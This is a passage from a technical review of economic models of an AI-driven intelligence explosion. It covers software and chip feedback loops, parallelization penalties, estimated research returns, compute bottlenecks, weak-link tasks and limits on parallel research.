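log A(t) ≈ r × log A(t−D)

The logarithm of software therefore grows by a factor of r in each period. Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay turns the explosion into double-exponential growth of this kind. With r = 1.4 and a delay of three months, the logarithm rises about 3.8-fold a year, so a tenfold improvement grows to roughly 7,000-fold a year later. The curve has no vertical asymptote, but that would matter little to people living through it. With r below 1, growth still slows down.

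The delay may also shrink. Training a leading system now takes months, but if better algorithms cut the computing it needs by a factor of 30, a company could train a system ten times larger in a third of the time. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it, provided each training run is somewhat shorter than the last. That condition is too weak, because the total training time can still grow without limit. This happens if runs take 2 months, then 1, then two thirds of a month, then half, and so on, or if they settle at a minimum length of a day. By contrast, if the first run takes 2 months and each later run takes 80 percent as long as the one before, the total is ten months.

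Ord also points out that a model in which A counts AI workers per chip describes what he calls a labour explosion, in which the workers become more numerous but no more intelligent. He takes this as a lower bound on what might happen, since AI systems could also work on improving their own intelligence.

### Copies, speed and judgment

Better software can let the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher, run each copy faster, or run copies with better judgment. Only running more copies clearly incurs the parallelization penalty. A team that thinks and works twice as fast finishes a year's work in six months, and its members still see every earlier result before choosing their next step.

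With N copies that each work at speed S, the idea equation is therefore

dA/dt = S·N^λ·A^(1−β)

If a fraction s of every proportional gain in software goes into speed and the rest into copies, S grows as A^s and N as A^(1−s). The exponent λ in the explosion condition gives way to a combined exponent:

s + λ·(1−s) > β

With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, r is 0.67 if all the gains go into copies, and growth does not explode. If half of them go into speed, the combined exponent is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, which exceeds β, so growth explodes. It explodes whenever more than one third of the gains go into speed. With an initial growth rate of 1 a year, the explosion takes ten years if half of the gains go into speed and two and a half years if all of them do.

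Speed helps more when the parallelization penalty is heavier. At λ = 0.4, putting half of the software gains into speed multiplies the effective return to research by 1.75, whereas at λ = 1 it makes no difference. The benefit is limited in practice because thinking faster doesn't shorten an experiment that runs for a week.

Judgment is harder to model. The usual model treats a better researcher as equivalent to some number of worse ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that, under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a good one, counting copies of an AI researcher understates the effect of better software.

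In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure judgment separately from coding skill. The AI model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code and runs the experiments on a single chip. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 human experts do the same eight tasks under the same conditions and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. A model that reaches the baseline score in half the chip time has a multiplier of 2.

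The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. These gains should largely avoid the parallelization penalty, since the chip runs one experiment at a time and a better model reaches the same result sooner on the same hardware.

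The study's other measure, the models' final scores relative to the experts', doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The models have become much quicker at reaching the level of a good human but are improving beyond it slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, which probably makes AI look more capable than it is. When they put their trend into an existing forecasting model, a substitution they describe as naive, the probability of an explosion driven by better judgment alone rose from 51 to 88 percent.

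### Estimates of r for software

Researchers estimate r for software as they do for the whole economy, but use growth in software efficiency in place of TFP growth. Erdil and colleagues, usually measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field, found an r of about 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimization), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the data efficiency of AI systems that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated an r of 1.89 for language models, the kind of AI most likely to do the research.

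| Estimate | Software | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought | AI software in general | about 1–4 | none given |
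| Forethought, fixed chips | AI software in general | about 0.5–2 | none given |

Most of these central values are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include 1. Most estimates also measure the computing needed to train a system, whereas the loop depends on the computing needed to run one. Forethought starts from 1.4 for image recognition and raises it by up to a factor of two for each of two reasons. First, improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting and fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training. Second, a more efficient training method can produce a more capable system, which an efficiency measure doesn't count.

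The estimate for language models in *Efficiency vs Capability* is the simplest to reproduce. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year (a continuous rate of 0.86) and efficiency 2.5-fold (0.92), so r, the ratio of the efficiency rate to the staff rate, is 1.07. Staff growth is reasonably well known, but published figures for efficiency growth vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list threefold a year for training, tenfold for the whole process of building a system, and 1.5-fold for training at small scale. With the same staff growth, these give an r of 1.3, 2.7 and 0.5.

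The lowest estimate comes from researchers who retrained old designs with and without individual innovations. By their account, efficiency improved almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but 2,700-fold of that came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. The remaining gain is only 2.6-fold in 11 years, which would put r at about 0.1. This is probably too low for a fixed stock of chips, which would still be large enough for the scale-dependent innovations to work. However, a fixed stock would rule out new ideas that become worth finding only at the next scale, which is one reason Forethought lowers its range to 0.5–2 when the number of chips is fixed.

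### Experiments also need chips

The more serious objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers halves the chips each has for experiments.

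Suppose first that thinking and experiment chips combine as in the research formula used earlier, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 and an exponent w on thinking. Research input then grows only w times as fast as software, and the condition becomes

w·r > 1

At r = 1.4, the exponent on thinking, w, must be at least 0.71 for w·r to reach 1. The estimate of r must also be lowered, because experiment chips contributed to past progress and grew faster than staff. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of spending, and about a third of the cost of training leading models has gone to researchers' salaries. If w is one third and chips have grown 3.3-fold a year, research input has grown at 1.08 a year, instead of 0.86 for staff alone. Efficiency growth of 0.92 then gives an r of 0.85 and a w·r of only 0.28. Even the tenfold annual improvement at the top of the range gives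 a w·r of only 0.71, so on these assumptions a software explosion would not occur on fixed chips.

If thinking and experiments are poorer substitutes than that, the loop fails at any r. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited thinking can at most double research input, as in the earlier example with capital and labor. At r = 1.4 and λ = 1, software growing at 1 a year would speed up to at most 2 a year. Five years later it would have improved 19-fold, but its growth rate would have fallen to 0.25 a year. Without the bottleneck, its growth rate would have become infinite after three and a half years.

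Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. They used data on how the mix of chips and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. The elasticity is about 2.6 if compute is measured as total computing power, which means thinking could easily replace experiments. If compute is instead measured as the number of experiments a company could run near the size of the largest current model, the elasticity is about zero, and extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

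The two versions give opposite answers to the main question, and the data are limited. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Several replies to the objection rely on better algorithms reducing the compute each experiment needs, so that the same chips can run more experiments. If the compute per experiment falls as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, both inputs grow with software and the condition is again r > 1, where r is the lower value that counts experiment chips as an input (0.85 in the calculation above). This argument fails if experiments have to be as large as the leading models, because better algorithms improve those models too, and the number of full-size experiments that fit on the chips stays the same.

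But small experiments may be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Forethought adds that AI researchers with plenty of time to think could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. They could also concentrate on prompting and fine-tuning, which need little computing power.

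The *TasteVal* results support part of this, since a multiplier of 2.3 means that better judgment had the same effect as more than doubling the chip time. For judgment alone to keep the loop going, its multiplier would have to keep rising as software improves. If the penalty λ applied to it in full, the multiplier would have to rise by more than 1/r percent for every 1 percent improvement in software, or 0.71 percent at r = 1.4. The recent trend can't show whether it would rise that fast on a fixed stock of chips, because newer models were also trained with more computing power.

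### While people still do some of the research

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability* instead lets the share of tasks that only people can do shrink as software improves, without ever reaching zero. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity σ of 0.61 in the main calculation. An explosion with a fixed number of chips and people then requires two returns to be above 1.

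The efficiency return is the familiar r, which measures how fast the supply of AI researchers grows on tasks that AI can already do. If it is below 1, AI takes over more and more tasks but spreads the same computing over all of them, and no additional researchers arrive to speed things up. The capability return measures how fast the human bottleneck loosens:

capability return = (rate at which the human-only share shrinks) / ((1−σ) × growth of research input)

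If this is below 1, AI becomes ever more productive at its own tasks while research waits for people to finish theirs.

Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so the calculation uses the time horizon of AI systems to estimate the human-only share. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the systems complete half the time. Based on data on how long research tasks take, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. Excluding the part of the trend due to larger training runs, the human-only share falls by about two thirds a year. The capability return is estimated at 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but its range is wide, from 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency return is 1.07, as shown in the table, which is barely above the threshold.

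Across 200,000 random draws from the plausible range of each input, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent. That figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how the ranges were chosen. Efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of the draws, and knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. At the central estimate, reducing the efficiency return by 6 percent would prevent the explosion. The model counts only chips that run AI researchers, so the experiment problem is an additional obstacle.

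Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration while people still do much of the work. They measure progress by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculate that acceleration can sustain itself only if a one-point rise in the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Using AI companies' reports of how much AI speeds up their engineers, they estimate that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that it has been rising.

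Nine percent is 60 percent of the required strength. If this is treated as a loop gain of 0.6, a 1 percent improvement from any outside source eventually grows to 2.5 percent, so AI would already be adding a lot to its own progress without being able to sustain it. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organization that employs two of the paper's authors, describes the calibration as very loose. In its note on the paper, METR says that the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

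Crossing the 15 percent line would not guarantee that growth keeps accelerating, because AI may help with only some parts of the software. Suppose two necessary processes each take half of the computing needed to train a system, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the computing for that process to almost nothing, training becomes at most twice as efficient, and progress then slows to the pace at which people improve the other process.

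## Software, chips, general research and goods production linked together

AI can help produce more AI by improving AI software on a fixed stock of chips, designing better chips, improving technology in the rest of the economy, and making goods whose sale pays for more chips. Each of these feedback loops may be too weak to sustain itself, but their effects add up. Davidson and colleagues (2026) model all of them in one economy.

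### Four sectors and one pool of AI labor

The quantity of AI labor, X, is the product of three things:

X = S·H·C

S is the level of software, measured by how many AI workers a given amount of computing can run. H is the level of chip technology, measured by how much computing a dollar spent on chips buys. C is the output the economy has spent on its chips. Doubling any one of them doubles AI labor. The letter A means technology in the economy as a whole, as it did before the section on software.

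| Sector | What it produces | How that leads to more AI labor |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | better software, S | the same chips run more AI workers |
| Chip research | better chips, H | each dollar buys more computing |
| General research | better technology, A | output rises, and part of it buys chips |
| Goods production | output, Y | part of it buys chips |

AI labor does a share f_S of the tasks in software research, f_H in chip research, f_A in general research and f_Y of the labor tasks in goods production. People do the remaining tasks. For now, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1.

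### The condition, term by term

Suppose AI labor rises by 1 percent.

In goods production, labor input rises by f_Y percent. Output first rises by (1−α)·f_Y percent. The capital stock then grows too, which multiplies the gain by 1/(1−α), so output and chip purchases end up f_Y percent higher.

Research input to software rises by f_S percent, so software ends up f_S·r_S percent better, where r_S is the return to software research. Chips likewise end up f_H·r_H percent better.

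General research raises technology by f_A·r_A percent. Capital amplifies this as well, so output and chip purchases rise by f_A·r_A/(1−α) percent.

S, H and C multiply one another in the formula for X, so the four percentages add. Growth explodes if the original 1 percent leads to more than 1 percent of additional AI labor:

f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

If AI does no software or chip research, this condition reduces to f_Y + G > 1, from the section on goods production. If AI does only software research, the condition is f_S·r_S > 1, which becomes r > 1 when AI does all of that research. The parallelization penalty λ affects the research terms through r, but does not affect f_Y.

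Four loops that each return 0.3 percent would die out separately, but together they return 1.2 percent and growth becomes explosive. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note that drew on the model's mathematics before the model was published, already added up returns in this way.

### The general rule

The simple sum works only if every loop passes through the same pool of AI labor. Davidson and colleagues also derive a condition, based on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, for research sectors that help one another in any pattern.

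The table has one row and one column for each technology. Each cell gives the percentage by which a 1 percent improvement in the column's technology eventually raises the row's technology, after one round of research. Any small improvement produces gains that can be calculated from the table, and those gains produce further gains in the same way. After enough rounds, the gains settle into fixed proportions, and each further round multiplies all of them by the same factor. This factor is the table's largest eigenvalue, and growth explodes if it is greater than 1.

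Software and chips can produce explosive growth together even if neither technology helps its own research. Suppose 1 percent better software leads to 2 percent better chips, 1 percent better chips lead to 0.4 percent better software, and neither technology helps its own research. A 1 percent software gain then comes back as 0.8 percent after two rounds. The factor per round is the square root of 0.8, or 0.89, so the loop dies out. If 1 percent better chips instead led to 0.6 percent better software, the gain would come back as 1.2 percent, the factor per round would be 1.10, and growth would explode.

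Cunningham and colleagues use a related method. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each input to what it produces, multiply the elasticities along each loop and add up the results. They point out that the elasticities can change as AI improves, so a loop strong enough to accelerate today may not remain so.

### The thresholds at measured returns

Davidson and colleagues set r at about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research, and labor's share of income, 1−α, at 0.6. The condition becomes

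f_Y + f_S + 5·f_H + 0.53·f_A > 1

If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, that share is multiplied by 7.53, so the threshold for explosive growth is 1/7.53, or 13 percent. At 15 percent, a 1 percent increase in AI labor leads to a further increase of 1.13 percent, then 1.28 percent, and so on. AI would have to do 17 percent of the tasks if it worked only in software and chip research, 20 percent if it worked only in chip research, and about 100 percent if it worked only in software research.

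Chip research accounts for two thirds of the total weight of 7.53. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in goods production. The numbers above give a ratio of five. The ratio of chip research to general research is a little over nine, which may be the source of their figure.

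The 13 percent threshold seems low compared with what AI already does in software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that its systems completed 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. Anthropic rated this share itself, and the share isn't necessarily equal to the exponent f_S. If it were, software would contribute 0.26 to the sum, and AI would still have to do 11 percent of the tasks in each of the other three sectors.

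Below the threshold, steady growth rises slowly at first and then very fast. With the same automated share f everywhere and a population growing at rate n,

growth of output = 1.53·n·(1−f)/(1 − 7.53·f)

| Share of tasks AI does in every sector | Steady growth of output per person, n = 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% a year |
| 4% | 1.1% |
| 8% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.6% |
| 12% | 13% |

Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the steady growth rate of total output. The formula gives a slightly larger increase, from 1.5 to 3.6 percent a year. Growth per person starts from a lower base and doubles at about 4 percent automation.

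### An explosion within six years

Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation, based on recent trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in the other sectors. Simulated output becomes infinite within six years. In their column, they call the simulation an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration that leaves out bottlenecks.

Under this condition, 5 percent is enough because fully automated software research with r at 1 is already exactly at the threshold, so any positive contribution from the other sectors pushes the total above it. Goods production adds 0.05, chips add 0.25 and general research adds 0.03, bringing the total to 1.33.

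For the same reason, the result depends heavily on the estimate for software. If r for software were below 0.67, the sum would be less than 1 and growth would settle at a steady rate. Several of the ranges in the previous section extend below 0.67, and counting the chips used in experiments lowers the estimates further. But the 13 percent threshold hardly depends on the software estimate. It is 14 percent if r for software is 0.5 and 12 percent if it is 1.9, the highest central estimate that Chan and colleagues cite.

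The six-year figure also depends on λ, although the condition contains only r. When AI does all software research and r is 1, the growth rate of software itself grows at λ times the growth rate of computing. The world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to the estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that Davidson and colleagues use. If that continued for six years, software would be improving more than a thousand times as fast as at the start if λ is 1, but only about four times as fast if λ is 0.2. Computing can't grow this fast indefinitely, because companies have achieved this pace by spending a rising share of their income on chips.

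Davidson and colleagues note that, as in the simpler models, an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach infinite output.

### If AI copies are worse at dividing up research

The returns of 1, 5 and 0.32 are for human researchers. If AI copies divide up research less well than people do, λ falls while β stays the same, so r falls too. Suppose this halves every r.

| Where AI does tasks | Automated share needed at measured returns | Share needed if AI halves every r |
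|---|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% | 23% |
| Software and chip research | 17% | 33% |
| Chip research only | 20% | 40% |
| Software research only | about 100% | not possible |

The threshold for all four sectors rises, but less than doubles, because the penalty does not apply to goods production. This exemption matters more as the penalty gets heavier. When AI does half of the tasks in every sector, growth still explodes even if every r falls by almost 85 percent.

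The six-year explosion is more sensitive to r. A fall of about a quarter in the sum would be enough to prevent it, and halving every r lowers the sum in that simulation from 1.33 to 0.69. AI would then have to do 13 percent of the tasks in the other sectors, instead of 5 percent, to cause an explosion, even with all software research automated. A heavier parallelization penalty therefore matters most if AI automates software research quickly and the rest of the economy slowly, which is roughly the order in which AI companies are proceeding.

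AI copies could also turn out to coordinate better than people, which would lower the thresholds.

### How secure the estimate for chips is

The low thresholds depend mainly on the return of 5 for chip research, but different ways of counting that research gave values from 2.6 to 7.

| r for chips | All four sectors | Software and chip research | Chip research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10% | 13% | 14% |
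| 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 18% | 25% | 33% |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% |
| 0 | 39% | 100% | not possible |

Forethought gives several reasons to adjust the estimate that r is 5. That estimate includes all spending on chip research, including laboratories and equipment. If human thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs, as the note assumes, doubling only the thinking gives an r of about 3. Better chips also allow companies to train more capable models, which might double r to 6. The easiest improvements are gone, so r should be falling, perhaps to 4. Experts also expect the current way of making chips to reach physical limits, which lowers the estimate further. Forethought still considers r comfortably above 1, and puts the chance that chip research alone could sustain accelerating AI progress at very roughly 65 percent.

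The doubling for more capable models is a guess and the largest of the four adjustments. Without it, an r of 3 or somewhat less is easier to defend, and the uniform threshold is then closer to 20 percent than to 13 percent.

A more basic problem is that the return was estimated for 1971 to 2014, while the loop needs it to hold in the future, when progress would be much faster. The 5 percent improvement in chips for each 1 percent increase in research is a long-run ratio from an industry that had time to build new factories for each generation. If AI doubled the speed of chip design, factories would still have to be built and equipped before anybody could use the designs. The condition for an explosion leaves out such delays because it concerns only the long run, but the six-year date depends on them.

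Even with no progress in chips, the threshold for uniform automation is 39 percent. The remaining total weight of 2.53 consists of 1 from software research, 0.53 from general research, and 1 from goods production, which requires no estimate of research returns. The return of 5 for chips is therefore decisive for the claim that a small amount of automation is enough for explosive growth, but matters much less for the claim that a large amount would be.

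### When the slowest tasks hold back the rest

All the thresholds so far assume that abundant AI labor can make up for scarce human labor. Suppose instead that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. The automated share f in the condition then gives way to AI's weight v, which is the percentage by which a sector's labor input rises when AI labor rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 1, v equals f. Otherwise

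v/(1−v) = (f/(1−f))^(1/σ) · (L/X)^((1−σ)/σ)

where L is human labor. As X grows, v shrinks. If σ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in AI labor with no new automation lowers v from 13 percent to about 0.15 percent, and a loop that was just strong enough to explode almost disappears. Davidson and colleagues call this endogenous dampening, because the growth of AI labor itself weakens the loop.

Automating more tasks raises v again. For v to stay constant, the right-hand side has to stay constant, which requires

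f/(1−f) to rise at least in proportion to (X/L)^(1−σ)

For the feedback loop to keep its strength, the ratio of automated to human tasks must grow at least 1−σ times as fast as AI labor per person. If automation is that fast, growth can still explode, and the result in the paper by Davidson and colleagues holds.

The stock of AI computing grows about 3.3-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given performance by about two thirds a year, a threefold gain. Together they would raise AI labor about tenfold a year, or a hundredfold in two years. With σ at 0.5, the ratio of automated to human tasks then has to rise tenfold in two years for growth to explode. Starting from 13 percent, AI would have to do 60 percent of tasks after two years and 94 percent after four. With σ at 0.3, it would have to do 79 percent after two years and 99 percent after four. These requirements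 assume today's pace and become stricter as growth accelerates. AI would have to do all tasks by the date of the explosion.

Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and Korinek, treat the result as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion. They add that data are lacking on which tasks will remain hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow progress.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how automation contributed to American growth since 1950. In its model, each task uses either machines or people, whichever costs less, and tasks are weak links, meaning that output depends most on those done worst. The preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. The paper estimates that machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent.

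If the elasticity were 1, capital's share would have risen roughly in line with automation. In their account, two forces nearly cancelled. Automation raised capital's share by shifting more tasks to machines, while rapid improvement lowered it by making the machines' output cheap. On this reading, the same dampening that could weaken the AI loop has operated for seventy years.

In their estimates, the ratio of automated to human tasks rose about ninefold over those 73 years, whereas the calculation above for σ = 0.5 requires a tenfold rise in two years.

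The historical estimates are shaky because nobody records which tasks machines take over. Jones and Tonetti, whose paper is marked preliminary, asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for the rate of automation in each sector, a measurement they call heroic. They find that in the private business sector, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at their respective tasks. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points.

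To show how much weak links matter, they ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American output. Producing it in unlimited amounts would raise output by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3 and by 2 percent if σ is 0.5. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which is a third of the economy, would raise output by about 18 percent if σ is 0.3 and 50 percent if σ is 0.5, and would more than triple it if σ is 0.75.

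This calculation holds research fixed, so it doesn't test the software loop in the four-sector model, where better AI software matters because it speeds up research. Jones and Tonetti add research in a second model, where ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Research uses the same mix of tasks as goods production, so weak links hold back both.

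In the model, if AI continues the historical pattern of the private business sector, growth rises to only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead improves and automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite, but not until around 2060, and only because machines eventually take over every task.

Research also has a strong effect on their machines. In the long run, 1 percent more research makes machines 1.4 percent better in the historical case and 3.3 percent better in the computer case. The comparable figure for software and chips together in the four-sector model is 6 percent. A larger difference is that an elasticity of 0.3 makes almost complete automation necessary.

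A few tasks may always need people. Jones and Tonetti's examples are helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten classroom. If such tasks make up 5 percent of the total, infinitely productive machines doing the other 95 percent would raise output about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3, or 20-fold at σ = 0.5. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year.

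*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the weak-link argument to research. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Growth therefore won't speed up until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. If choosing hypotheses is one of them, the usual measures of AI progress in research, which mostly track coding, would overstate how close research is to full automation.

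The main dispute is whether the past pace of automation is a good guide to the future. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) is a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, whose fastest scenario has growth reaching 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. This is a personal forecast with no model behind it, but it challenges the right assumption. The computer industry has the fastest record in Jones and Tonetti's data, and that record reflects people and ordinary software automating one task after another. An AI system that can learn most jobs could take over many tasks at once, and no industry's history is a guide to how quickly the remaining tasks would be automated.

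## A ceiling on how much research can run in parallel

Every threshold so far assumes a constant λ, which means that multiplying the number of researchers by ten speeds up research by the same factor whether the team starts with ten people or ten million. In a July 2026 article for Epoch AI, Trammell uses the example of a robot factory to argue that this can't be right. If λ were 0.8 at every scale, a team about 800,000 times as large would make a year's progress in ten minutes. But no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over, and they couldn't start one round until they had finished the last.

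At any moment, he argues, there is a limit to how much research effort can be useful at once, and better tools raise that limit. With an accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, the engineers could test many changes at the same time. He calls the tools and methods that raise the limit parallelization technology. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more computing at once, are another example. Useful research input is whichever is scarcer, the research input itself (R) or the ceiling set by parallelization technology (P):

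useful research input = min(R, P)

Trammell thinks that in the past the ceiling usually rose fast enough that the shortage of researchers limited research more than the ceiling did. Automated research could reverse this, because the number of AI researchers may grow far faster than any human workforce has. The software loop that Forethought analyzed has no such ceiling.

### Three cases

If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input, the ceiling never holds research back and the earlier results still hold. If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, Trammell expects an explosion that takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

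He describes these cases in words. The following formula is only an illustration of them, not his own equation. Take AI software on a fixed stock of chips, where research input grows in proportion to the level of software, A, and let the ceiling grow as A^π. (Here π is an exponent, not the number 3.14.) Once the ceiling holds research back, the idea equation becomes

(dA/dt)/A proportional to A^(λπ−β)

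Growth explodes if λπ is greater than β, or

π > β/λ = 1/r

At λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, r is 1.6 and π has to be above 0.625. The table assumes that the ceiling holds research back from the start and that software initially grows at a rate of 1 a year.

| π | What happens to software |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | infinite after 3.3 years, as without a ceiling |
| 0.8 | infinite after 7.1 years |
| 0.7 | infinite after 16.7 years |
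| 0.625 | grows exponentially |
| 0.5 | growth rate halves in 10 years |
| 0 | growth rate halves in 2 years |

At π = 0.7 the explosion takes five times as long as at π = 1. The lower r is, the faster the ceiling has to rise for growth to explode. At r = 1.89, the highest central estimate for language models, π has to exceed 0.53, and at r = 1.07 it has to exceed 0.93. If r is below 1, growth doesn't explode at any π, because there aren't enough AI researchers even without a ceiling. So the historical estimates of r still matter, but Trammell's point is that an r above 1 isn't enough on its own for growth to explode.

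Li and colleagues use the same algebra to model developers moving a growing share of AI workers out of capabilities research, for example into safety work. With their central estimates, an explosion turns into exponential growth if that share reaches 47 percent when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85 percent when it is a thousand times as capable. A ceiling on parallel research that idled the same shares of AI researchers would have the same effect. A constant idle share only delays the explosion. At λ = 0.8, keeping half of the AI researchers idle makes the wait 1.7 times as long.

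History can give a lower bound on π. Suppose r was 1.6 for human researchers. If the ceiling kept up with them, it rose by at least 1 percent for every 1.6 percent improvement in software, or 0.625 percent for each 1 percent. If better software was the only thing raising the ceiling, π is therefore at least 0.625, which is exactly the threshold. If the ceiling only just kept up with human researchers, growth after automation would be exponential.

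This inference has two weak points. The ceiling may have started far above the number of researchers and risen slowly ever since, in which case π could be much lower. It may also have risen for reasons that have nothing to do with AI software, such as faster chips and better communication. If such outside improvements raise the ceiling by a rate p each year, and π is below the threshold, software settles at

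growth of A = λ·p/(β − λπ)

With p at 5 percent a year and π at 0.5, software grows by 40 percent a year. Before automation, with research input growing by 10 percent a year, it would have grown by 16 percent a year. Growth is permanently faster but doesn't accelerate forever, as in Trammell's last case.

### Steps that have to wait

Trammell shows that no number of chips would make it feasible to run every possible experiment at once and pick the best result. A model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Just storing them all with today's technology would take a cube so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

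Researchers have to choose their experiments, and good choices depend on earlier results. Some steps within a single experiment also have to happen in sequence. In model training, some computations need the output of earlier ones. More chips therefore allow more training runs at once, but each run gets shorter only if technology improves, for example through faster chips.

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to recognize when a crash program could build artificial general intelligence, gives this ceiling as a reason why more money may not speed up a project. A project can fund several promising approaches at once, but it has to solve sub-problems in order if they depend on one another. Slow feedback has a similar effect. If a robot has to learn in real time in the physical world, the learning time limits the speed of the whole project.

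Amdahl's law, a standard formula from computer science, shows how such steps affect estimates of λ. Suppose a tenth of a project's work must be done in sequence, and the rest can be divided among any number of researchers without loss. With N researchers, the project runs 1/(0.1 + 0.9/N) times as fast as with one.

| Researchers | Speed of progress | λ implied by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
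| 1 | 1 | – |
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.03 |

Somebody who compared one researcher with ten would estimate λ at 0.72, a light penalty, and would predict that a thousand researchers work about 146 times as fast as one. The true figure is 9.9, and no number of researchers can reach 10. Estimates of λ from human research are based on team sizes that people have tried, so they can't show where the ceiling lies if nobody has come close to it. In this example, the ceiling rises only if the work that has to run in sequence gets shorter. Halving that work raises the maximum speed from 10 to 20 times that of one researcher.

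### Coordinating a million researchers

Thinking is easier to divide than a training run, but researchers still have to avoid duplicating each other's work. According to Trammell, a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from each other's results, spread out across the promising directions and combine their findings.

*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a system that runs many research projects at once. Separate groups of AI agents produce ideas, proposals, experiments and papers. In each group, one agent produces a draft and another, working from a fresh context, looks for faults in it. Adding projects is easy because the same 18 agent roles serve all of them. It is harder to decide which project should advance, which draft needs criticism and which line of work should stop. An AI dispatcher makes these decisions after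 reading the state of all the projects. It ran for a month without human intervention.

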